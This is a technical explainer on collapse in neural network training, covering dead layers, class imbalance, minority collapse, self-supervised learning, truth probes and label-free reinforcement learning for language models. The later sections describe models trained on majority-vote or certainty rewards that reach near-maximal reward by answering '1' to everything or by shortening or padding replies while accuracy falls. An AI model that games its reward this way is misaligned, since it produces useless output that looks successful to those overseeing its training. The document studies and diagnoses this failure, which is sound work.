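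This can save many training steps. Adam, a common optimiser, moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, a bias starting from zero would need about 4,600 steps to reach −4.6 on its own. In practice, changes in other weights also lower the output, so it usually takes fewer steps.

With the bias set, the loss in that example starts at 0.056, the loss of the best constant output, and any lasting fall below this on new data means the network must be using the inputs. A flat loss could still mean either a plateau or a dead network, because the new bias does not revive a dead layer, and even a healthy network can take much longer to learn rare classes than common ones.

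### A control run without the input

Karpathy also suggests training a copy of the network with every input set to zero. This copy can only learn a constant output, so its loss is what to expect from the real run if the network ignores its input. Shuffling the inputs among the labels is an alternative that keeps the inputs realistic but breaks their connection to the labels. It is the better choice for a network without biases, which may be unable to change its output when the input is zero. The comparison should use held-out data, since a network can memorise shuffled training examples.

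If the real run does better than the control, it has left the constant stage. If the two match, the real run may be on a plateau or dead, or a bug may be removing the useful information before it reaches the network. If the control beats the best constant score, there is probably a different problem, such as the length of the input leaking information about the label.

Small differences between the runs are easy to miss, so both runs should use the same large evaluation set. When 1% of cases are positive, a constant output has an expected loss of 0.056. On a batch of 256 cases, the standard error of the measured loss is about 0.029, half the expected loss. On 10,000 cases, it is about 0.005.

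How many steps to wait depends on the task. One practical rule is to give the real run twice as long as the control takes to flatten. If the two runs still match after that, the next checks take only minutes and can show whether waiting longer makes sense.

### Overfitting a single batch

A working network with enough capacity should memorise a handful of examples. Training on the same few examples repeatedly, without data augmentation, until the loss is close to zero tests this. Karpathy suggests using as few as two. They must have different labels, because otherwise a constant output would solve the task. When only 1% of the data is positive, this means choosing the batch by hand.

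If the loss falls close to zero, the network can use its input, and the flat loss in the full run is more likely to be a plateau. If the network is dead, the loss stops at the value given by the best constant output for that batch, which is 0.562 with two positives and six negatives. A bug in the data or the loss code can cause the same result, as can two identical inputs with different labels.

The test is worth running twice, once from fresh weights and once from the weights of the stalled run. If only the fresh network passes, something went wrong during training, perhaps because the learning rate was too high. If both fail, the fault is probably in the design, the starting weights or the code. The batch should include cases from each important group, since a network can be dead for one group and work for the rest.

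A working network can usually memorise a small batch, such as eight examples, within a few hundred steps. If the loss has levelled off by then at the value the best constant output would give, a longer full run is unlikely to help. A network that memorises the batch may still fail on the full task, because memorising eight examples is much easier than finding a pattern that works for new ones.

### Dead units and gradients in each layer

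The last check is to run a few thousand varied inputs through the network and count, in each layer, the units that output zero for all of them. It is normal for a ReLU to output zero on about half the inputs, and a healthy network can have some units that always output zero. If every unit in a layer always outputs zero, the layer is dead, and the network's output is constant unless a skip connection bypasses that layer.

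On a plateau, gradients may be small but are generally nonzero in every layer. In the layers before a dead layer, they are exactly zero, while the final bias keeps a nonzero gradient until it reaches the best constant. The team should log the size of each layer's gradient separately, on a logarithmic scale, to avoid mistaking a small gradient for a zero one.

For networks without ReLUs, a better test is to pass two different inputs through the network and measure the distance between their internal values at each layer. If the distance shrinks to almost nothing before the last layer, the network is close to constant even though it has no dead units. A transformer early in training can look like this and still recover, as OLMo-2 did between steps 150 and 600, so the team should repeat the measurement every few hundred steps.

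If the distance is growing, or the gradients are nonzero and the single-batch test passes, training is worth continuing even while the loss is flat. Waiting does not help when a layer is fully dead and has no path around it, because further gradient steps cannot bring it back. The run has to restart from new weights or from a checkpoint saved before the layer died, with a lower learning rate, normalisation or a different type of unit.

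## Rare positives: classifiers that always say no

A fraud detector or disease test that outputs "no" for every case may have learned nothing from its inputs, or it may rank the cases well but score none of them above the usual 50% threshold. If it ranks them well, lowering the threshold quickly fixes the problem. If every case gets the same score, no threshold helps, and the network needs longer or different training.

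### Low scores and constant scores

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease. A ranking classifier sorts the patients into three groups:

| Score | Patients | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 0.04 | 800 | 32 | 768 |
| 0.0009 | 9,000 | 8 | 8,992 |

These scores are calibrated, which means that 30% of the patients with a score of 0.30 are sick, and so on. A constant classifier gives all 10,000 patients a score of 0.01, which is also calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers flag nobody and have an accuracy of 99%. Lower thresholds separate them:

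| Threshold | Ranking classifier | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | flags nobody | flags nobody |
| 0.1 | flags 200, of whom 60 are sick | flags nobody |
| 0.02 | flags 1,000, of whom 92 are sick | flags nobody |
| 0.005 | flags 1,000, of whom 92 are sick | flags all 10,000 |

The constant classifier can only flag nobody or everybody. Its AUROC is 0.5 and its log loss is 0.056, compared with 0.94 and 0.032 for the ranking classifier.

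A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if a missed case costs as much as a false alarm. If a patient has probability p of being sick, clearing the patient has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and flagging the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/50, or 0.02. The ranking classifier then misses 8 patients and raises 908 false alarms, which is as bad as 8 × 49 + 908 = 1,300 false alarms. The constant classifier does best by flagging nobody, which is as bad as 4,900 false alarms.

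A threshold can work even when the scores are close together, as long as their order predicts the label on new data. The near-constant network described earlier outputs 0.0101 for the sick and 0.0100 for the healthy, so a threshold of 0.01005 separates them perfectly. If the scores vary widely but only for irrelevant reasons, such as the brightness of a scan, no threshold helps.

### How the common class dominates early training

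When positives are rare, a network in the constant stage described in the last section answers "no" to everything. The common class causes this by pushing down the bias in the last layer. If a new network outputs 0.5 for each of 60 negatives and one positive, each case contributes its output minus its label to the gradient on the bias. The negatives contribute 60 × 0.5 = 30 and the positive contributes −0.5, so training lowers the bias and every score falls.

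This continues until the output reaches the base rate, 1/61. By then, the average loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.08, but the loss on the positive case has risen from 0.69 to 4.11. The two classes' contributions to the gradient are now equal in size for the first time, with 0.98 from the positive and 60 × 0.016 = 0.98 from the negatives.

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, extend this argument to all the weights of a network. They split the gradient into one part for each class. For a small enough step, the loss on the rare class falls only if

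1 + C cos α > 0,

where C is the size of the common class's gradient divided by the size of the rare class's gradient, and α is the angle between them. At the start of training, C is roughly the imbalance ratio. If C is 60, the rare class's loss falls only when the angle is below about 91 degrees, so even a slight conflict between the two gradients makes the network worse on the rare class. The common class has no such problem, because its condition contains 1/C instead of C.

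In their experiment with a ratio of 60:1, recall rose to 1 for the common class and fell to 0 for the rare class within the first epoch (one pass through the training data). After about 200 epochs, the network was still not learning the rare class. The team then rescaled the two gradients to equal size at every step, which sets C to 1. This removed the initial drop, and the network did better within about 200 epochs than it had in 3,500 epochs of ordinary training.

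That experiment computed each gradient from the whole dataset. Most training uses small batches, where rescaling the two classes' gradients to equal size is not enough. At 60:1, a batch of 122 cases contains about two positives. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so if individual cases vary equally in both classes, the rare class's gradient is about √60, or 7.7, times noisier than the common class's. Much of the rescaled gradient then points in the wrong direction. In Francazi and colleagues' experiments, filling every batch with equal numbers from each class prevented the drop.

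These dynamics are another reason to distrust short trial runs, since every setting may at first show zero recall on the rare class. The team expects the wait to grow in proportion to the imbalance ratio, so a setting that needs 50 epochs at 10:1 might need about 500 at 100:1.

### Late learning is often memorisation

A network that recovers on its training data may still fail to recognise new positives. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained small networks on 30 two-class datasets with ratios from about 2:1 to 129:1. Accuracy on the common class reached at least 99% within three epochs. On most datasets, training accuracy on the rare class fell to 0% early on and later rose to nearly 100%. But the networks generally recognised far fewer rare cases in the test data, which suggests they had memorised the training examples.

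The outcome also depended on how well separated the classes were and, apparently, on the number of rare cases. One dataset of network attacks had an imbalance ratio above 100:1 and only about 22 rare cases, but its classes were so well separated that the network learned both at the same speed. A mammography dataset with a ratio of 42:1 and about 260 rare cases avoided the early drop, while a dataset on *E. coli* proteins with a slightly lower ratio but only seven rare cases showed it.

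A fifth of each dataset was held out for testing, so the *E. coli* test set can only have contained one or two rare cases, and recall measured on so few is unreliable. The pattern across all 30 datasets is stronger evidence than any single result.

### When several rare classes merge

Many monitors have more than one rare class. A content filter, for example, may look for threats, self-harm and instructions for weapons. It can fail by treating all the rare classes as the same.

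The last layer of a typical classifier has one vector of weights, w, for each class. The earlier layers turn an input into a vector of features, h, and the score for a class is the dot product w·h plus any bias. If two classes have the same weight vector and the same bias, they get the same score on every input.

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, predicted that this happens to rare classes and then found it in real networks. Their layer-peeled model keeps only the last layer. It replaces all the layers below with a freely chosen feature vector for each training example, as if those layers could produce any features at all. It then minimises the average cross-entropy under two limits:

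(1/K) Σₖ ‖wₖ‖² ≤ E_W and (1/K) Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ ‖hₖ,ᵢ‖² ≤ E_H.

Here K is the number of classes, nₖ is the number of examples in class k, and E_W and E_H are upper limits on the average squared lengths of the vectors. These limits stand in for weight decay, a common penalty that keeps weights small.

When all classes are the same size, the best solution spreads the class vectors as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is −1/(K − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes. When some classes are R times larger than the others, the vectors of the rare classes move closer together as R grows. Above a threshold ratio R₀ they become identical, which is called minority collapse. The network then gives all the rare classes equal probability on any given input.

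Merging the rare classes raises the average loss very little. Suppose seven common classes have 5,000 examples each and three rare classes have 5 each, so the rare classes make up 15 of 35,015 examples. If the network recognises that an example is rare but gives each rare class a probability of one third, its loss on that example is ln 3 = 1.10 nats. Averaged over the whole dataset, this adds only about 0.0005 nats. Separating the rare classes would use up some of the limited vector length, and using that length to separate the common classes lowers the loss more.

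The team trained two standard types of image network, VGG and ResNet, on photographs and on pictures of clothing. In both networks, the rare-class vectors became parallel once the ratio was high enough. A ResNet with seven common classes reached full collapse at 5,000:1 on the photographs and 3,000:1 on the clothing, which left one or two training images in each rare class.

In another experiment, more relevant to ordinary practice, the team kept five or six images in each rare class and increased only the number of images in the common classes. At a ratio of 1,000:1, test accuracy on the rare classes was lower than with equal class sizes. Adding more negatives to a training set can therefore make a classifier worse at finding positives.

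### The role of weight decay

The threshold ratio depends on the strength of weight decay. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) takes the thresholds from the earlier network experiments. Collapse occurred at a ratio of about 100 with a weight decay of 0.005, but only above 1,000 with a weight decay of 0.0005.

They also prove that without any regularisation, the optimal solution of a similar simplified model has no minority collapse at any finite ratio. If half of the K classes are rare, the cosine between two rare-class vectors is

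(R − 7) / (R − 7 + 2K(2 + √((R + 1)/2))).

For ten classes this gives:

| Imbalance ratio R | Cosine between two rare-class vectors |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.87 |

The vectors move closer together but become identical only in the limit. This does not contradict the finite threshold of Fang and colleagues, because their model always limits the lengths of the vectors. With a penalty of strength λ on both the weights and the features, Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that collapse requires

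R > (1/(2Kλ) − ρ) / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of classes that are rare and each rare class has one example. For ten classes, half of them rare, the ratio must exceed 19 when λ is 0.005 and 199 when λ is 0.0005. These figures do not carry over directly to real networks, where weight decay does not penalise the features themselves, but they show the same roughly tenfold shift as the experiments.

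A classifier can avoid minority collapse and still fail on new examples of rare classes. The same team trained a ResNet on ten classes of photographs, five with 5,000 images each and five with 50. The network classified every training image correctly, but on new images its error rate was 9.7% for the common classes and 98.1% for the rare ones. Training accuracy alone would not have revealed this failure. At the same 100:1 ratio, the error rate on rare classes was only 6.2% for handwritten digits, which are much easier to tell apart.

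### When every class collapses

Strong regularisation can also make the whole network constant. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, derive an exact condition for a simplified model whose features cannot be negative, like the outputs of a ReLU. A class with nₖ examples collapses if

nₖ ≤ N² · K/(K − 1) · λ_W · λ_H,

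where N is the total number of examples and λ_W and λ_H are the penalties on the weights and the features. The features of that class become zero, so its examples all produce the same output. If the largest class also falls below this limit, every class collapses, and all the weights and features are zero.

The photograph dataset above has N = 25,250 and K = 10. If the two penalties are equal, the classes with 50 images collapse once the penalty reaches about 0.00027, and those with 5,000 images at about 0.0027. Unlike the thresholds for merging, this condition also applies to a classifier with a single rare class.

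The factor N² implies that more data makes collapse more likely at a fixed penalty. This is because the model averages the loss over the examples but sums the feature penalty over them, so the penalty grows with the dataset. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the weights, whose number stays the same as data is added, so this result is not a reason to avoid collecting more data.

This kind of collapse can also happen when classes are balanced. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, studied squared error with classes of equal size. When regularisation is strong enough, the only optimum has every weight at zero and a final bias of 1/K for each of the K classes, so the network gives the best constant output for every input. When a network collapses on common and rare classes alike, lowering the weight decay is easy to try.

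### Collapse before there is a classifier

In contrastive learning, a network learns to place similar examples close together and different examples far apart, and teams often train a classifier on the resulting features. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) shows that rare classes can merge at this stage too. The paper considers one common class and at least two equally rare ones, with feature vectors of length at most 1. With InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive loss, the optimal features of all the rare classes are guaranteed to merge into one point once the common class makes up 92.92% of the data. This holds for any number of rare classes and comparison examples.

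Rare classes can also merge when the imbalance is less extreme. In an experiment with 2,700 images of one class (90% of the data) and 150 each of two others, the two rare classes ended up at practically the same point. They stayed apart when the common class made up only 50% of the data.

The merged point lies opposite the common class. A classifier trained on these features could still tell that an input is rare, but not which rare class it belongs to. For a content filter, that may be enough to send a message to a human reviewer, but not to choose between blocking it and offering help. Adjusting the classifier's thresholds cannot separate the rare classes again, so the team has to retrain the features.

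### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Effect on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Only the final yes or no | More false alarms | None |
| Class weights | How much each class counts in the loss | Large, noisy steps from a few rare cases | Inflates rare classes, but a formula can correct this |
| Oversampling the rare class | How often rare cases appear in a batch | Memorisation of repeated cases | Same as class weights |
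| Undersampling the common class | How many common cases the network sees | Lost data | Same as class weights |
| Focal loss | How much easy cases count in the loss | An extra setting to tune | Distorts them, with a more complicated correction |
| Logit adjustment | Each class's score, by its log base rate | More false alarms | None if the team keeps the original scores |

**Class weights.** If each positive counts w times as much as a negative, a network that would have output the probability q instead outputs

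s = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

When 1% of examples are positive, giving positives a weight of 99 moves the best constant output from 0.01 to 0.5. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a true probability of only about 8%. The formula q = s / (s + w(1 − s)) converts a score s into the true probability q, where w is the weight on positives. It is accurate as long as the network has fitted the weighted loss well.

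In this example, a weighted score above 0.5 means the same as an unweighted score above 0.01. A perfectly trained network would therefore flag the same patients with a weight of 99 as with no weight and a threshold of 0.01. Weights are better than a lower threshold only if they help the network learn better features, for instance by strengthening the rare class's gradient early in training. Francazi and colleagues found that the ratio between the class gradients stops following the imbalance ratio as training continues, so the weights also become less suitable over time.

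**Resampling.** Repeating each positive w times gives the same average loss as weighting it by w, but it also puts more positives in each batch. Fang and colleagues tested oversampling on the clothing images at a ratio of 1,000:1. It raised accuracy on the rare classes from 20% to 57% for a VGG network with five common classes, but only from 5.5% to 8.1% for a ResNet with seven. Repeating the rare images 1,000 times, which makes the classes equal in size, never gave the best test accuracy. The gains are somewhat optimistic because the team reported the best of four oversampling rates as measured on the test set.

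In the 30-dataset study, Mustapha and colleagues found that oversampling generally improved recall on the rare class, mostly while lowering recall on the common one. Large gaps remained on the most imbalanced datasets. The oversampled runs stopped once ten epochs had passed without improvement, whereas the original runs lasted at least 250 epochs, so some of the difference may come from shorter training.

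**Focal loss.** Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced this loss in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, for a system called RetinaNet that finds objects in photographs. RetinaNet checks about 100,000 candidate boxes per image, and nearly all of them contain only background. Its loss for one box is

−α(1 − p)^γ ln p,

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, α is a class weight and γ controls how strongly the loss discounts easy cases. With γ = 2, a background box that the network already gets right with p = 0.99 keeps only 0.01% of its cross-entropy, while an object with p = 0.1 keeps 81%.

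RetinaNet also sets the bias of its last layer so that every box starts with a 1% probability of containing an object. With ordinary cross-entropy and no such bias, training diverged. With the bias alone, training reached an average precision of 30.2 on a standard benchmark. Class weights raised this to 31.1, and focal loss raised it to 34.0. Much of the benefit came from the starting bias, which requires no extra computation.

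Focal loss also changes the best constant output. With 1% positives, γ = 2 and no class weights, that output is about 0.15 instead of 0.01, so comparing the average score with the base rate would not detect the collapse.

**Logit adjustment.** In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021) subtract the logarithm of each class's base rate from its score before choosing the highest. This favours classes that the input makes more likely than usual. With two classes, it is the same as setting the threshold at the base rate. In the example at the start of this section, the ranking classifier would then flag 1,000 patients and find 92 of the 100 sick ones, while the constant classifier would give both classes the same adjusted score for every patient.

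You can also make the adjustment during training by adding each class's log base rate to its score inside the loss. The network then learns scores suited to equally common classes, and adding the log base rates to those scores recovers ordinary probabilities.

**Finding more positives.** Reweighting a handful of positives does not make them more varied. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this problem in the classifier behind its moderation service. Some kinds of harmful text are so rare in real traffic that random sampling finds few examples. OpenAI therefore also had people label texts that the current model scored above a threshold or for which its prediction was uncertain. This approach needs a model that already ranks texts to some extent. A collapsed model gives every text the same score,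 so selecting texts this way is no better than random sampling.

### What to log

The simplest signal is the number of positive predictions at the threshold the team plans to use. A count of zero is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the classifier has collapsed, since both classifiers in the opening example flag nobody at 0.5. The sum of the scores doesn't distinguish them either, because it is about 100 for both, which matches the true number of sick patients.

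The team should also log the average and spread of the scores separately for each true class. In the opening example, the ranking classifier gives sick patients an average of 0.19 and healthy ones 0.008. The constant classifier gives both groups 0.01 with no spread. A small spread within each class is harmless if the averages are far apart, because an excellent classifier might give nearly every sick patient 0.99 and nearly every healthy one 0.01.

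Logging recall and loss for each class, on both training and held-out data, shows whether the network is learning the rare class. The loss on that class often rises at first towards ln(1/base rate), which is 4.6 with 1% positives. If it later falls on held-out data, the network has begun to recognise rare cases. If recall rises only on the training data, the network is probably memorising, and more epochs are unlikely to help. With several rare classes, the team should also log a confusion matrix and the cosine between those classes' last-layer vectors. A cosine that approaches 1 means the classes are merging, and the team can respond with lower weight decay or moderate oversampling before the run ends.

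## Training without labels: objectives that a constant satisfies perfectly

The classifiers in the last section had labels, so a constant output always left them with some loss. Labels are expensive, and several training methods reward agreement or certainty instead. A model learns to give matching outputs for two versions of an image, compatible outputs for a statement and its negation, or the same answer each time it attempts a problem. A constant output can get a perfect score on all of these:

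| What the objective rewards | Score of a constant | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Two views of an image get similar vectors (negative cosine similarity) | −1 | −1 |
| A statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1 (squared error) | 0, if the constant is 0.5 | 0 |
| An answer matches the majority of the model's own answers | 1 | 1 |
| The model is certain of each token it writes (average entropy) | 0, if it always writes the same text | 0 |

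The constant is a true optimum of these objectives, so some other part of the method has to prevent collapse.

### Matching two views of an image

In self-supervised image learning, a network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that another program can use, for example to classify the image. Random cropping and colour changes produce two variants of each training image, called views, and the network learns to give both views similar embeddings. In complete collapse, the network gives every image the same embedding, so the views match perfectly but the embedding is useless.

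Contrastive learning avoids complete collapse by also pushing the embeddings of different images apart. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) showed that pushing them apart isn't necessary. Its network, SimSiam, turns two views of an image into embeddings z₁ and z₂. A small extra network, the predictor, turns z₁ into a guess at z₂, and the loss is the negative cosine similarity between the guess and z₂, plus the same comparison with the views swapped. The gradient computation treats the target z₂ as fixed, which is called stop-gradient, so training only moves the guess towards the target.

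Chen and He trained SimSiam on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a simple classifier using its embeddings reached 67.7% accuracy. When they removed only the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its minimum of −1, every image got the same embedding, and accuracy fell to the chance level of 0.1%. Removing the predictor also caused collapse, because the stop-gradient then only halves the gradient without changing its direction. Batch normalisation, which fixed the dead networks described earlier, did not prevent this collapse.

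A constant still has a loss of −1 with the stop-gradient in place. It is apparently hard to reach by training from a random start, but Chen and He leave the reason open. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small network trained on handwritten digits. A measure of distance between representations kept shrinking towards zero without the stop-gradient but levelled off with it. The collapsing run had the lower training loss, so choosing by loss would have picked the wrong run.

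*VICReg* (2021) instead changes the objective so that a constant scores badly. It has three terms. The invariance term pulls the two views together, the variance term keeps each dimension of the embedding spread out, and the covariance term discourages dimensions from varying together. In the variance term, a dimension with standard deviation S across the batch pays

max(0, 1 − S).

A constant has perfect invariance and no covariance, but it pays nearly 1 in every dimension.

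Using the standard deviation instead of the variance matters because a penalty on the variance gets weaker as the network approaches collapse. For an embedding at distance δ from the batch average, the gradient of the variance is proportional to δ, and the gradient of the standard deviation S is proportional to δ/S. If all the embeddings move 100 times closer to their average, the first gradient becomes 100 times smaller while the second stays the same.

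*The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin* (2026) tested this by changing the weight of the variance term over five orders of magnitude. Both versions collapsed when the weight was low enough, but the version that used the standard deviation collapsed only at weights 35 to 130 times lower than the version that used the variance. EB-JEPA, a 2026 software library that the study builds on, also uses the standard deviation.

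### Measuring the spread of embeddings

Chen and He detected collapse by scaling each embedding to length 1 and measuring the standard deviation of each dimension across images. The standard deviation is 0 if the output is constant and about 1/√d if the embeddings are spread evenly in all directions, where d is the number of dimensions. SimSiam's embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, so a healthy value is about 0.022.

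This check can miss a partial collapse. Suppose a network maps half the images to a vector v and the other half to −v, where every entry of v is 1/√d. Each dimension then has a standard deviation of exactly 1/√d, but the embedding shows only which half an image belongs to.

RankMe, a measure that Quentin Garrido and colleagues introduced, detects this by estimating how many independent directions the embeddings use. It starts from a matrix with one embedding per row and computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the embeddings extend in each direction. If pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, then

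RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

Embeddings that use 100 directions equally score 100, and the network that outputs only v and −v scores 1. A network that gives every image the same nonzero vector also scores 1, so the standard deviation is needed to tell these two networks apart. VICReg's covariance term penalises the two-vector solution directly, because all its dimensions vary together.

In the run without the stop-gradient, the loss and the standard deviation both reach their limits early, and Chen and He don't report which does so first. The standard deviation is the more useful warning sign, because a falling loss normally looks like progress. Accuracy at chance level is also ambiguous, because Chen and He point out that a run whose loss diverges can end at chance without collapsing.

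### Looking for truth inside a language model

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a direction in a language model's internal activations that separates true statements from false ones. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". A small classifier called a probe reads the model's activations for each statement and outputs the probability that it is true. If these probabilities are p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", the loss is

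(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement achieves this without using the activations. The second part, the confidence term, penalises that solution:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
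| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the loss includes both terms, a constant output p gives a loss of (2p − 1)² + p². This is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.20. A probe whose loss stays at 0.20 is probably outputting 0.4 for every input.

Even with the confidence term, a probe can reach zero loss by giving every "yes" statement a probability of 1 and every "no" statement a probability of 0. The method then answers "yes" to every question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's activation, and do the same for the "no" statements. A linear probe's average score, before conversion to a probability, is then the same for both groups, so the probe can't put all the "yes" statements above the threshold and all the "no" statements below it.

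A probe could still reach a loss of zero by answering "yes" to questions about sport and "no" to everything else. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that any yes-or-no property of the questions gives such a solution, and found cases in which the method learned an irrelevant feature of the text. These probes depend on the input, so neither the loss nor the spread of the outputs reveals the problem, but checking the answers to some labelled questions can. Labels are also needed to tell which end of the direction means "true", since reversing a perfect probe leaves its loss at zero.

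### Rewarding the majority answer

A language model can train on mathematics problems without an answer key by attempting each problem several times and treating its most common answer as correct. Attempts that give this answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

This reward compares only answers to the same problem. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at each of 16 problems. If all 32 attempts at each problem agree but the 16 problems get 16 different answers, the reward is 1, and an answer gives ln 16 = 2.77 nats of information about which problem it answers. If the model answers "1" every time, the reward is still 1, but an answer gives no information about which problem it answers.

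In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw a model move to this second state. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 problems. At first, its accuracy on held-out competition problems rose about as fast as in a run with the true answers. Accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then fell, while the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with incoherent text and the final answer "1". They describe the changes in reward, divergence and accuracy as simultaneous, so none clearly gave an early warning. The text before the answer was nearly random, so an alarm for low entropy could have missed this collapse.

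*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) explains why the answers to a single problem converge. Training that fully optimises the reward with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β = 1 and each round uses the previous model as its reference, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that the likeliest answer's probability converges to 1, whether or not the answer is right.

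That result doesn't explain why different problems end up with the same answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to weights that all prompts share. In the paper's simplified model, each possible answer has a bias that raises its score on every problem. When "1" wins the vote on some problems, training raises its bias, which makes "1" more likely to win on the others.

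Near collapse, this reward also penalizes correct answers. If 15 of 16 attempts output "1" and the other is correct, GRPO gives the correct one an advantage of −3.87, whereas a lone success got +3.87 in the earlier example with true labels. Once all 16 attempts agree, their rewards have zero variance and provide no learning signal.

Ye and colleagues measured the result on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. During training, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, out of a maximum of 2 for agreement and correct formatting combined, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, nearly all of the model's answers were "1". About 2.4% of the true answers were also "1", so the model was no more accurate than one that always answers "1".

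The number of distinct answers dropped as accuracy collapsed, though the study doesn't establish which dropped first. Unlike accuracy, the number of distinct answers can be measured without labels. The KL divergence rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. Because the answer is only a small part of a reply, an average over all tokens can hide this change, so the divergence on answer tokens is worth logging separately.

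Tests on other tasks can miss the collapse too. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after models trained on majority votes collapsed on mathematics, they still performed about as well as before on coding and general-knowledge tests. Their reasoning text stayed mostly structured, unlike the incoherent text in Shafayat and colleagues' run, and the damage was concentrated in the final answer.

### Rewarding certainty

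Training can also reward a model for confidence in its own output. The reward may be the average log-probability the model assigns to the tokens in its reply.

The model can raise this average, and so become more certain, by writing less or by filling the reply with repetition. Suppose a reply has 100 difficult tokens with a log-probability of −1 each and 100 easy ones with −0.1 each, for an average of −0.55. Deleting the difficult tokens raises the average to −0.1. Keeping all 200 tokens and adding 800 repeated ones with a log-probability near zero raises it to −0.11.

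Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, saw both forms. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 6,753 programming problems, using four rewards for certainty. By step 100, average reply length had fallen from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 in a run whose reward came from testing the code. But an appendix reports that three of the four rewards, also with 16 attempts per problem, led to replies of about 8,000 tokens by steps 150 to 170, close to the limit of 8,192. The runs may have passed from one form to the other, but the study doesn't report this. An alarm on reply length should therefore have a lower and an upper limit.

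Entropy gave an earlier warning than accuracy in at least one case. When the model was rewarded for a large gap between its two most likely tokens, accuracy peaked at 15.0% around step 40. By step 50, entropy had already fallen from about 1.05 to between 0.76 and 0.80, and by step 105 it was about 0.13.

Catching the problem early can make it easier to repair. Jin and colleagues trained a model on one certainty reward, then switched to rewards from code tests. Switching at step 50 gave an accuracy of 15.1%, about the same as using code tests from the beginning, while switching at step 105 gave only 12.0%. The difference was smaller for the other three rewards.

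These coding models had not collapsed to a constant, because they still solved roughly 8% to 14% of the problems. Low entropy means a model gives nearly the same reply each time it sees the same prompt, but its replies to different prompts can still differ. When Ye and colleagues rewarded low entropy on writing tasks, the model did collapse to a constant, answering nearly every prompt with three dots.

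He et al. compared majority voting with four certainty rewards on mathematics. Rewarding the probability of the whole reply made replies shorter, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewards based on average entropy led to repetition. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty, which compares the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, declined more slowly. Even with the most stable settings the team found, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

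### Keeping the reward away from the answer

Ye and colleagues' remedy, outcome masking, still calculates the reward from agreement between answers but leaves the answer tokens out of the gradient. Training can then change an answer only through the reasoning before it or the weights the two share. The full method also gives partial credit to minority answers and has the model compare pairs of its solutions.

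On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the full method averaged 35.2% across nine benchmarks, compared with 32.6% for the best checkpoint of the majority-vote run and 35.6% for training with true answers. It stayed stable for ten passes through the data, and removing the mask brought the collapse back. With a partial mask, training remained stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of their usual gradient from the reward, declined gradually at half, and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

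A constant answer still earns full reward under this method. Ye and colleagues prove that the mask removes the direct push towards common answer tokens, and that a collapse of the reasoning would incur a KL penalty that grows with the reasoning's length. They don't prove that this penalty always exceeds the reward for agreement, so the evidence that masking prevents collapse comes from experiments on fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters.

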